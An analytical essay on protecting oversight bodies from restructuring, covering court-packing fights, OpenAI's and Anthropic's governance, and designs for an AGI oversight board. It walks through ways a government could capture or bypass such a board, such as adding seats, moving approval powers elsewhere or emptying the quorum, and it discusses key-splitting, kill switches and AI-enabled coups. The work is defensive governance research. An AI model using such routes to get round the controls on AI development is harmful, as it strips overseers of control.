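Members of Congress have tried at least twice to fix the US Supreme Court's size in the constitution, as Germany did for its court. In 1954 the Senate took up Senator John Butler's constitutional amendment to set the number of justices at nine. It would also have made justices retire at 75 and barred them from becoming president or vice-president for five years after leaving the Court, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Composition and Jurisdiction of the Supreme Court* (1954). The amendment won two-thirds of the Senate vote but failed in the House. According to Brewminate's summary of the report by Joe Biden's commission on the Court, supporters and opponents agreed that only a constitutional amendment could freeze the number.

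On September 2, 2026, the House voted on a shorter version of the amendment that would have done nothing except fix the Court at one chief justice and eight associate justices. The vote was 212 to 206, 67 short of two-thirds. Every Republican who voted supported it, but only one Democrat did, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of September 2, 2026* (2026). Even if the House had passed it, the amendment would still have needed two-thirds of the Senate and the approval of 38 states, as de Guzman (2026) pointed out in *How Democrats Are Pushing for a Supreme Court Overhaul*.

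The debate, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), was mostly about who would benefit. Andy Biggs, the Arizona Republican who led the supporters, said that nine was not a magic number but that a Court of fixed size could not grow whenever a new party won an election. Another supporter noted that the liberal justices Stephen Breyer and Ruth Bader Ginsburg had both thought nine the right size. Jamie Raskin, a Maryland Democrat, answered that the amendment would lock in a 6–3 conservative majority that Republicans had built by blocking Merrick Garland's nomination and rushing through Amy Coney Barrett's.

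Biggs replied that members had introduced the same amendment under both Trump and Biden. This does not answer Raskin, because Republican appointees held the majority both times. But Raskin's objection does not show that leaving the number open is safe, since a Republican Congress could also add seats. Raskin's stronger point was that Republicans had been content with eight justices for most of 2016. The amendment would have stopped Congress from changing the number of seats, but it would not have stopped the Senate from leaving one empty.

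Germany's amendment passed easily partly because no party stood to gain from it. Judges had long needed a two-thirds vote, which forced German parties to agree on them, so entrenching the court's structure did not lock in a majority for one side. A US amendment would have a better chance if neither party could predict which of them would benefit, for instance if it fixed the number of justices and introduced staggered eighteen-year terms that began several elections later.

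### Whom a threshold protects

A supermajority threshold protects a body only while no faction has enough votes to meet it. A faction that does can rewrite the rules and appoint its own people. If its support then falls, the same threshold protects those appointees from everyone else. Hungary's two-thirds laws worked this way for Fidesz after 2010.

Raising the threshold for amendments makes it harder to take over a body, but also harder to reverse a takeover. Just over a third of members can block a change under a two-thirds rule, and just over a fifth can under a four-fifths rule. Fidesz and its ally held 263 of 386 seats in 2010. If all amendments, including changes to the threshold itself, had required four-fifths, they would have needed 309 seats to amend the constitution alone. The same rule would have stopped Tisza from doing so in 2026, when it held 141 of 199 seats, even if Fidesz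 had found another way to take over the court.

The strength of a two-thirds threshold depends on the voting system, and the threshold is a much weaker safeguard in Hungary than in Germany. Tisza won more than two-thirds of Hungary's seats with 54 percent of the vote. In Germany, seats roughly follow votes, so a single party would need the support of nearly two-thirds of voters to amend the Basic Law alone.

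This is also why the timing of Germany's amendment mattered. The Bundestag voted two months before an election, while no authoritarian party held the third of the seats needed to block it. The Social Democrats, Christian Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats had sponsored the amendment. After the February 2025 election, these parties were a few seats short of two-thirds and would have needed votes from the Left or the far-right AfD to pass it. The Left had supported the amendment, according to The Swiss Times' *Reform of the German Constitutional Court adopted* (2024), so it might still have passed, but with much less room for disagreement.

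A rule can require agreement between named sides instead of a number of votes, as Hungary's old nominating committee did and Israel's 2025 rules do. A party that wins a landslide still needs the other side's agreement. But a large party can set up a friendly "opposition", much as Republicans on the US Civil Rights Commission became independents. The requirement also needs protection from repeal, since Fidesz repealed the Hungarian version.

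### Protection without a legal threshold

Some arrangements last for decades without special legal protection. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) calls this functional entrenchment, in contrast to formal entrenchment through rules about elections, repeal or amendment. Its main example is Social Security, the US public pension system. Congress could repeal it by an ordinary vote, but the programme created millions of beneficiaries who would fight to keep it. Franklin Roosevelt intended this, and boasted that "no damn politician" could ever scrap it.

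Levinson and Sachs identify three ways to entrench something informally. Politicians can pass policies that strengthen their allies or weaken their opponents, as Wisconsin's Republicans did in 2011 by restricting public-sector unions that supported Democrats. They can change who belongs to the political community, for example through immigration law or by admitting new states. Or they can move decisions to an institution more responsive to their allies.

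The first method can protect a board if enough people depend on its work and would notice an attack. Public opposition helped defeat the 2023 plan to change Israel's judicial selection committee, and North Carolina's voters rejected a new elections board in 2018. But many boards do work that few people follow, and people can stop a change only if they hear about it in time.

The third method shows why packing is attractive. A party that fills a court with allies on long terms gives future decisions to people who share its views, and it can keep that advantage after losing an election without a supermajority rule. Levinson and Sachs are not persuaded by the usual reasons for condemning formal entrenchment while tolerating the informal kind. A board's designers therefore don't keep the future open by refusing to entrench its rules, and they may leave the board to whichever party fills it first.

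### When to leave the rules open

Entrenchment also preserves mistakes. The people who design a new institution can't be sure how many members it needs or how long their terms should be, and entrenching these rules makes good changes as hard as bad ones. Posner and Vermeule describe ordinary law as a compromise between stability and flexibility, because a statute stays in force until legislators repeal it. Legislators can add a sunset clause where they want more flexibility. Posner and Vermeule would use entrenchment where the benefits of more stability outweigh the drawbacks.

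Germany waited 75 years to fix the size of its Federal Constitutional Court in the Basic Law. The drafters deliberately left most details of this new kind of court to ordinary legislation. Each senate began with twelve judges in 1951, and parliament cut the number to ten in 1956 and eight in 1963. If the Basic Law had fixed the original number, each cut would have needed a two-thirds majority in both chambers. According to the Bundestag's explanatory notes, by 2024 eight judges per senate had worked well for decades, and an expert commission had endorsed that number in the 1990s.

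Waiting was also risky, because a hostile majority could have used the same flexibility at any time before 2024. Germany had no such majority, but Hungary did in 2010. A country that might face one could entrench some rules earlier than others. The right number of members may take years of experience to find, so it makes sense to leave that open at first. A rule that no change may shorten a sitting member's term or take effect before the next election is much safer to fix from the start, because a later legislature can still correct the number.

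## How well are the oversight boards of AI companies protected from restructuring?

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a body meant to hold the company to its stated purpose when investors would prefer something else. OpenAI's is a charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Charters, bylaws and contracts that the companies wrote themselves, rather than any statute, set each body's size and determine who selects its members.

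### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity and added a for-profit company in 2019 to raise money. The charity's directors controlled that company and chose their own successors. Investors had no vote, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board.

OpenAI's board had nine members at the start of 2023. Three left during the year and the others did not replace them, so a majority took four votes instead of five. On November 17, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They also removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, as chair.

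Within five days the directors had agreed to take Altman back. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned, and Microsoft had offered to hire them. Investors pressed for Altman's return, and the dispute endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. D'Angelo was the only one of the six people on the board before the dismissal who stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers took the third seat. Altman regained his own seat in March 2024.

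Nobody changed a composition rule at OpenAI. The old directors gave up their seats under pressure, much as Bolivia's judges did when Melgarejo stopped paying them. They had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and investors could not remove them. A law firm's review for the new board concluded that they had acted within their discretion, although it also found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. But most of the company's value depended on its staff, who were free to leave. The directors also explained little at the time, which made it hard to win support. Former directors have since testified that Altman misled them, as Fortune (2026) reported, but they did so more than two years later, when it could no longer affect the outcome.

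### OpenAI's restructuring in 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its charity's control of the business and give the charity shares in a new kind of company. Investors wanted ordinary shares, and SoftBank had made part of a large investment depend on the change. But the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities. After talks with them, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the charity would stay in control.

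On October 28, 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. The OpenAI Foundation received about 26 percent of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft. It controls the company through a separate right to appoint and remove all the directors.

At first, every director of the company also sat on the Foundation's board. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, was the only Foundation director without a seat on the company's board. The Foundation could therefore dismiss the company's directors only if some of them voted to dismiss themselves or their colleagues. OpenAI promised the attorneys general that within a year at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, would have no seat on the company's board. Two such directors can raise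 objections, but they can't outvote the rest of the Foundation's board.

The attorneys general won several other commitments:

- The safety committee stays with the Foundation and can order the company to reduce risks, even by halting the release of a model.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

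Some constitutional rules can be changed only with a second body's consent, and the last commitment is the closest OpenAI has to that protection. It is weaker, because notice only gives the attorneys general time to object or sue. Both are elected politicians, and their successors may care less. But they are outside the company, and in 2025 they changed its plans, which the 2023 board, despite its formal powers, had failed to do when the company's staff opposed it.

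Elon Musk's private lawsuit has been less effective. Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued over its turn towards profit, and a federal jury ruled against him on May 18, 2026. Fortune also reported on *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a paper by Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and Harvard doctoral candidate Idan Reiter. Fried argues that the 2025 conversion did not solve the underlying problem of placing guardians of a mission above investors. The events of 2023 support his argument, because the Foundation still oversees a company that needs its investors' money and its employees' work, and either group could threaten to withdraw again.

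### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from early on, and it created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trust holds Class T stock, which has no financial value but lets the trustees elect directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees were to choose one of five directors at first, then two, then three. The board now has seven seats, and the trust fills four.

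The trust has five seats, one of which was empty in October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Of the five trustees Anthropic named in 2023, only Shah remains.

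The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic says they consult the company before choosing successors and have no financial stake in it. Having no stake protects their independence, but the short terms weaken it. Three trustees could apparently force out the other two by declining to re-elect them, and nobody outside the trust has a vote.

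The trust has been slow to use its power over the company's board. In April 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees had become a majority. The majority lasted only a few weeks, because another trust appointee, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, counted three directors from the trust and three from shareholders in early October, with Kreps's seat still vacant. Under the charter in force then, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

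Anthropic's rules are better protected against added seats. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, entitles the trust's directors to a majority of the board's authorized seats. Enlarging the board from seven seats to nine would therefore raise the trust's entitlement from four to five. But the trust has to fill those seats, and if it still had only three directors in place when the other side filled its four, it would be outvoted until it caught up.

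### The founders' share

Anthropic's seven co-founders keep control of most other shareholder decisions through a single Class F share, held by a company they own together. It carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. Public investors buy Class A shares, which together carry the other 49.9 percent. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that selling more stock to the public does not dilute the Class F vote.

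If most of the founders can't agree, the Class F votes follow the split among Class A holders. Dario Amodei would also have some influence over that split because he votes the shares of two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at the company for 90 days.

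The new share changed who selects the minority of the board. Previously, common shareholders elected two directors and preferred shareholders one. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve the change. The people who gave up votes therefore had a say, unlike the judges and lawyers who lost influence over appointments in Israel and Poland. The arrangement now appears to be in force. Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 17, and its chief financial officer reported selling listed shares ten days later (Rao, *Form 4*, 2026).

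The founders have enough votes on their own for a simple majority of the general vote on a charter amendment. But the directors have to propose the amendment first, and the founders can't make them do so while all four of the trust's directors are in office and oppose it. If one of those seats is empty and the chief executive can still break ties, the founders would need only the support of the third director from the shareholders' side.

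### Who can overrule the trust

Changing the terms of the trust's own stock was harder under the charter that applied before the listing. loops found that converting Class T into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several other classes. The charter contained no way for shareholders to override the trust, so loops concluded that any such mechanism had to be in the separate trust agreement, which was secret at the time.

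Anthropic has acknowledged since 2023 that "failsafe" provisions let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change its Long-Term Benefit Trust and the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. Critics worried that Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's biggest investors, might use these provisions. That is less of a concern now because both hold Class N stock, which has no vote except where the law requires one.

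In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic's founders can overrule the company's trust if employees join them. These employees receive Class E stock, which votes only on certain matters and which they lose if they go to work for a rival. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes the stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

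The founders therefore can't remove this safeguard alone. But OpenAI's experience suggests that employees may be a weak check when a chief executive and an oversight body are in conflict. More than nine in ten of OpenAI's staff sided with Altman within days, before they had heard much of the directors' case. Anthropic's employees could behave differently, particularly if they joined because of its concern with safety. A formal vote also gives people more time to think than a petition signed during a crisis. But many of Anthropic's employees own shares, so a decision by the trust that lowered the share price would cost them money.

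### The same checks on both companies

| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects its members? | Its own directors | Its own trustees, after consulting Anthropic |
| Could new seats on the company's board outvote its appointees? | No; it appoints every director | Only while it leaves its own seats empty |
| Which body has the safety committee? | The Foundation | The company's board |
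| Who could take away its powers? | Its own board would have to agree | Founders and employees together |
| Who else could object? | Two attorneys general | Large, long-standing shareholders |

OpenAI's arrangement is harder to change from outside than Anthropic's, because the Foundation must consent to losing its powers and public officials are monitoring the company. But OpenAI's overseers and the company's directors are mostly the same people, who have little reason to restrain themselves. Anthropic's trustees are separate from the company's board and have no stake in the business, but people who do have a stake can overrule them.

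The two companies also differ in how easily someone could move power over safety. OpenAI's safety committee belongs to the Foundation, so the company's board can't abolish it. Anthropic's is a committee of the company's board, and the trust can protect it only by keeping a majority on that board. The trust appointed both committee members, Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell.

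Enforcement is weaker at Anthropic too. In 2023 the trust agreement allowed the company, and groups of shareholders who had owned enough stock for long enough, to sue to enforce the trust. These are mainly the people the trust exists to restrain, so they might all be unwilling to sue if a trustee were dismissed.

### The case for keeping the rules flexible

Anthropic's main reason for the failsafe is that the trust is an experiment. The company expected the trustees to agree to most changes but wanted a way out if the design failed, and it planned to require larger supermajorities as the trust gained power. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the 2026 filing gives a similar reason, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", and describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

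A trust of five people who choose their own successors could go badly wrong, and nobody could repair it without the power to overrule it. Germany had a similar reason for leaving the size of its constitutional court to ordinary law for decades. But the trust's failsafe does not distinguish between a trust that has failed and one that is doing its job against the founders' wishes. Requiring reasons for an override, or a finding by someone outside the company, would separate the two cases better.

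Critics also objected that outsiders could not judge the arrangement. loops asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, and Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) called the trust opaque four days before the filing. Anthropic has since addressed much of this complaint by publishing the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits. Mowshowitz still objects that the trustees look like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. Anthropic says it wants trustees with AI safety expertise, but none of the four is known mainly for work on it.

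The trust's control of most board seats also exempts Anthropic from another safeguard. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which doesn't need an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is a co-founder and the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee. The trust still makes the final choice for its own seats.

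The balance will change when the founders leave and the Class F share is gone. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, but this will add little protection while the trust keeps its majority, because a hostile buyer could not win control through the other three seats. Staggered terms would matter most if the trust had also lost its stock. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the listing to put growing pressure on the company's governance. The trust has not yet had to win a public fight with the company's founders or investors.

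## How could the composition of an oversight board for AGI be locked in?

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the rules for their overseers themselves. A government that ran its own AGI project, or shared one with other governments, would need a statute or a treaty to set such rules. Researchers and politicians have published several plans for this kind of oversight, but most describe the overseers' duties in much more detail than who could replace them.

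### What people have proposed

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives the fullest plan for a national board. It assumes that the US government has brought AGI development under its direct control. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts, and the project would need approval from a supermajority of the board to begin a large training run, use a new model internally or give a model more access. For each step, the project's staff would have to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the step is safe.

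The AGI board's appointment rules would follow those of two nuclear regulators, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Each has up to five members, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, and no more than three may belong to one party. Hastings-Woodhouse does not specify the AGI board's size, its members' terms, or how to stop Congress from changing either.

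In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Developers would need the department's final approval before publicly releasing an advanced system, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary of the bill, describes a cabinet-level agency with an advisory board of AI experts. It doesn't specify the board's size, terms or appointment method. The board would only advise, and a president could change the department's decisions by replacing its secretary.

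Another Sanders bill does set the number of commissioners. Seven would run a $7 trillion AI wealth fund, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy*. But a later Congress could raise that number to, say, eleven with an ordinary law.

The White House accord of September 2026 relies on voluntary promises by six AI companies about internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, and they aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the end of January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company hires its own auditor, so it could presumably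 replace one whose findings it disliked. Desai (2026, *Schellman CEO*), whose firm sells such assessments, reasonably asked who would audit the auditors.

Of these plans, only one for an international project has a rule for amending the board's structure. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) drafts a treaty for a US-led organisation called Intelsat for AGI. Countries with more than 1 percent of the investment would sit on a board of governors, and their votes would be proportional to their ownership. The United States would have 52 percent, and eight other founding members would share 15 percent. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone, but deploying a model or amending the treaty would need a two-thirds majority.

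The United States might still be able to amend the treaty alone, because companies could own shares but not vote. If companies bought the whole 23 percent on offer to newcomers, and the organisation counted only shares that carry votes, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5 percent, which is enough to meet the threshold. Forethought's summary of the plan also requires two-thirds of the founding members (six of nine) to agree, which would prevent this, but the draft treaty leaves that condition out.

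The original Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network, limited how far new members could dilute the US vote. Its 1964 interim agreements gave the United States 60.1 percent of the votes at the start and capped the combined share of all later members at 17 percent, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). This kept the US share above half however many countries joined. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed another 12.5 percent of the votes on top of the US share, so the United States had to win over at least some European members. A treaty could use the same kind of cap to protect weaker members instead of the strongest one.

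### A nine-seat board under attack

None of these plans describes how a board would survive a hostile law, so this section uses a hypothetical board with nine seats. The head of government, the legislature and the national academy of sciences each fill three seats. The legislature needs a two-thirds vote to choose its three board members. Terms last nine years, one ends each year, and the three institutions take turns filling the vacancy. An AGI project needs six of the board's nine votes to start a large training run or use a new model.

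The attacker is a government with a bare majority in the legislature and three allies on the board. It wants approvals that the other six members refuse to give.

The wording of the six-vote rule affects how easily a government with three allies on a nine-member board can get around it. If the law requires "six votes", the government can add three friendly members and win with six of twelve. If the law requires "two-thirds of the members", the government would have to add nine members, but it could still win by removing opponents. If the law requires both six votes and two-thirds of the seats, removing opponents would no longer work, because three allies can't cast six votes. The government could still win by adding nine members or replacing three opponents.

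The table adds a counter-rule for each move. All of them assume that the government can't repeal the rule with its bare majority.

| Move | Counter-rule | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding seats | The three institutions share new seats equally and fill them only after the next general election | Courts |
| Removing seats | Each institution loses the same number, and a seat closes only when its holder's term ends | Courts |
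| Age limit | New age limits and qualifications apply only to later appointees | Courts, when a member sues |
| Abolition and re-creation | Sitting members move to whichever body takes over the approval of training runs | Courts, when a member sues |
| Transfer to a ministry | Only the board can approve a step, and the board decides which steps need approval | Courts and the staff who run the computing centres |
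| Rival body | A project needs the board's approval even if another body has approved it | Courts and the staff who run the computing centres |
| New selectors | An institution loses its seats only if it agrees | Courts, when the institution sues |
| Loss of quorum | Members stay until their successors arrive, and an empty seat counts as a vote against approval | The staff who run the computing centres |
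| Budget cut | The project pays the board a fixed share of its own spending, a year in advance | The national auditor |

Sharing new seats equally among the appointing institutions removes the government's incentive to enlarge the board. If three seats were added, the government would hold four of twelve and be outnumbered by four instead of three. However, nobody could quickly add three cybersecurity experts if the board turned out to need them. The rule also stops working if the government gains control of a second institution, because each expansion then gives it two friendly members for every hostile one.

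Reducing the board from nine seats to six by cutting every group's seats equally would leave the government with two seats. But if the law still required six votes for a decision, every remaining member would have a veto. Legislators would have to lower the required number of votes in the same law that cut the seats, which gives an attacker an excuse to lower it too far.

If sitting members are exempt from a new age limit, a member who is no longer fit for the job may stay, so the board needs a separate procedure for incapacity and misconduct. Members overseeing a secret project would need security clearances, which the executive branch usually grants and can withdraw. The government could use this power instead of an age limit to disqualify members one at a time. The law should therefore let a member keep the seat and the clearance until a court has reviewed the evidence.

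If members automatically move to whichever body takes over the board's powers, a government gains little by abolishing the board, but it also can't use a reorganisation to replace a bad one. A government could still split the approval power among several new bodies, leaving no obvious successor, and a court might take years to decide where the members belong. Judges would need the power to suspend the reorganisation in the meantime, as the EU's Court of Justice suspended changes to Poland's Supreme Court.

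Power can move from the board to a ministry under a rule that doesn't mention the board. Many AI rules apply only above a certain amount of computing, which Forethought's draft treaty sets at 10^27 operations and the Sanders and Casar bill at 10^25. If a ministry sets that threshold, it can raise it until the board has little left to approve. Better algorithms can also reduce what the board oversees, without anyone deciding to do so. If a developer learns to get the same performance from a tenth of the computing, a model that used to need 10^27 operations falls below Forethought's threshold. Letting the board set the threshold solves both problems, but then the board decides how far its own power extends, and developers will want to be able to challenge its decisions in court.

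A rival body is most dangerous when it comes with a rival project. A government could leave the board in charge of the official programme and move the important work to the military or a private contractor. The law should therefore cover anyone who trains a large model, whoever employs them. Such a law would duplicate some oversight, and it would still fail if nobody told the board about the second project.

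Locking in who selects the board's members protects the board only to the extent that those selectors can resist outside control. The academy of sciences is the obvious target. A government could cut its grants, change how it elects its leaders, or found a competing academy and call that one national. Requiring the academy's consent also has a drawback, because an academy that had become unrepresentative would keep its three seats unless it agreed to give them up.

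The quorum rule depends on what happens when the board does nothing. Emptying a body like the US Election Assistance Commission suits anyone who wants less regulation. But if a board must approve each step of a project, the project stops when the board can't vote, so opponents of AI could keep seats empty to force a pause. For example, the Sanders and Casar bill would pause advanced AI until a new department was fully staffed and had set rules, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). A president who liked the pause could extend it by not hiring people. A long stoppage would also give supporters of the project their best argument for abolishing the board.

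Paying the board a share of the project's spending ties its budget to its workload, though it may also make members less willing to shrink the project that pays them. Even a government that paid in full could still withhold test results or deny the board access to staff. Hastings-Woodhouse would give the board the same access to data centres, information and people as contractors working on site. This is a good standard because an outsider can check whether it is being met.

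### Four places to put the rules

| Legal home | Who can change the rules | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statute | The legislature, by an ordinary vote | One bill can repeal every protection |
| Constitution | A supermajority, sometimes with voters' or states' approval | Slow to adopt and slow to correct |
| Treaty | The member states together | A state can leave |
| Company charter or trust | Directors, shareholders or trustees | Does not bind a government |

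A statute is the realistic starting point because a legislature can pass one in months. Statutory rules against packing or restructuring the board would mostly serve as a warning system, because the government could repeal them but would have to do so openly. Until the government repealed them, a court could protect the board's members.

A constitution can protect a board's composition rules from being changed by a bare majority, but it is poorly suited to technical rules. A clause about models trained with more than 10^25 operations might be obsolete before it was ratified. A short clause providing that no change to a public board may end its members' terms would last longer. It could also cover election commissions and regulators, which would give more people a reason to support it.

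Under a treaty, no single government can rewrite the rules, and other members will notice if one tries. The main danger is that a member leaves. Under Forethought's plan, half of the project's computing would be in the United States, so a US government that left would take much of that computing with it. American courts might not prevent this, because when an act of Congress conflicts with an earlier treaty, they apply the act. A treaty also needs states that are willing to join. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the political will for their draft agreement does not yet exist.

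A charter or trust is the fastest option to adopt, and a company needs no politician's consent. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* objects that corporate governance was not designed or tested for controlling political power. It also warns that a chief executive could outwit the board or collude with it. In 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive, but he returned within days, and the stakes were much lower than they would be with AGI. A charter or trust is still useful as an additional safeguard, and as the only one until a government acts.

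No single legal instrument is enough to lock in the board's composition. A statute could set up the board, and a treaty could give other countries a share of control over the computing power. A constitutional clause on members' terms would be worth having in countries where amendment is feasible, which for now excludes the United States.

### What the United States can still do

Hastings-Woodhouse proposed copying the nuclear regulators nine months before *Trump v. Slaughter*. After that decision, a president could probably dismiss members of a board that licenses training runs at will, because the board would almost certainly be using executive power. Congress also couldn't adopt the nine-seat board unchanged, because neither Congress nor an academy may appoint people who enforce federal law. The academy could instead supply a list of names for the president to choose from, as the National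 Academy of Sciences does for the nuclear safety board.

Voting rules can partly replace the protection from dismissal that board members used to have. Suppose a five-seat board can have no more than three members from one party and needs four votes for an approval, even when seats are empty. A president who fires every opponent is left with three votes at most. To get a fourth, he needs someone from outside his party whom the Senate will confirm. He could pick a friendly independent, as the Civil Rights Commission's history suggests, and he could threaten to fire anyone who voted no. But dismissals alone could not produce an approval, provided that Congress bans temporary members and party caps survive any later court challenge.

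Congress can also keep the decision for itself by funding a government project in stages. If the money covers only one training run, the next run needs a new law, and inaction by either house stops it. This doesn't conflict with *Chadha*, because refusing to pass a spending bill has never required the president's signature. Staged funding works only for projects that depend on public money, and only while Congress is willing to withhold it.

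Congress could set up a body that inspects private developers and reports on them but has no power to approve what they do. Congress could then choose some of the body's members, as it does at the Civil Rights Commission, and the argument for presidential control would be weaker. The inspectors couldn't stop a training run, but they could tell Congress, the states and the public about it.

An international project would also limit the president's power of dismissal, because countries such as Canada or Japan would choose their own governors and the president could replace only the American ones. If a domestic board can no longer be made independent of the president, a treaty becomes relatively more attractive, including to Americans who distrust a future president.

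### Making the board's consent necessary in practice

The rules described so far all depend on people obeying the law or courts enforcing it. Forethought's plan adds physical controls. Each founding member would receive part of the project's encrypted model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and decrypting them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to kill switches for the data centres. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), which studies how a small group could use AI to seize power, likewise recommends sharing the most advanced systems among several stakeholders.

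The nine-seat board could control a cryptographic key divided into nine parts, one for each member, so that any six parts recover the key and any five reveal nothing about it. Operators would need the key to load a new model or move it to more computers. If a hostile law added nine members overnight, the new members would have no parts. The government would have a legal majority, but it would still need three of the six original members who oppose it to contribute their parts.

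The arrangement need not let old members block a lawful reform. Any six holders can recover the key and issue new parts, so they can leave out up to three who refuse to accept their successors. If more than three refuse, a court would have to order them to cooperate, and the controls would again depend on the law.

A split key offers little protection once a model is running, because computers have to decrypt the model to run it, and whoever controls the data centre may then be able to copy it. Permissions that expire would help. For example, the chips could stop working after 90 days unless six members renewed the permission. But Hastings-Woodhouse proposes only research on chips with built-in regulatory controls, and Forethought recommends dividing the weights only if it proves technically feasible, so a board's design shouldn't depend on either working.

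Hastings-Woodhouse would disconnect the project's data centres from outside networks for security, and points out that this rules out a remote kill switch. The president would instead order a designated person on site to shut the centre down. An international project could station its own staff at each centre, but the host government could have soldiers remove them. Anyone who holds a switch can also stop everything, and an allied government might use that power as leverage in an unrelated dispute.

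Physical controls would probably delay a takeover more than prevent it. A country that seized half the computing power could train a replacement model without anyone's key. Training it might take months, which would give courts, voters and other governments time to respond. András Jóri and most of the other Europeans who won their cases did not have that time.

### Objections

People who oppose giving a board veto power usually point to emergencies. Most emergencies in an AGI project would call for stopping, which need not involve the board. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any worried member of the technical staff halt a training run and let the president halt all of them, while the board would decide whether to resume. Emergencies that seem to call for going faster, such as news that a rival country is close to AGI, are harder to handle.

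Intelsat's rule for deadlocks is better than an emergency override. If members had not agreed on a budget, contract or launch within 60 days, the share of votes needed in addition to the American share fell from 12.5 percent to 8.5 percent. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 percent, so the Europeans could delay a decision but not block it permanently, and the United States still needed an ally. The nine-seat board could similarly require five votes instead of six after 60 days, but only for steps it can reverse. The government would still have to persuade two members outside its own group. An emergency should never be grounds for changing the board's membership, because that change would outlast the emergency.

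Another objection, that AI changes too fast for fixed rules, is true of computing thresholds and the list of dangerous abilities, which the board should be able to revise within weeks. It is much less true of the number of seats, because a nine-member board can consider a new kind of model as easily as an old one.

The risk of locking in a bad first board deserves more weight. Governments know how to recognise an expert in nuclear safety, but AI risk is a younger field. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts of catastrophic risk, and warns against treating a publication record in machine learning as a qualification to judge such risk. The first appointers may therefore choose badly in good faith. Staggered terms would partly remedy this, because the first members' terms would have to run from one year to nine, and each institution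 would replace one of its three members within three years.

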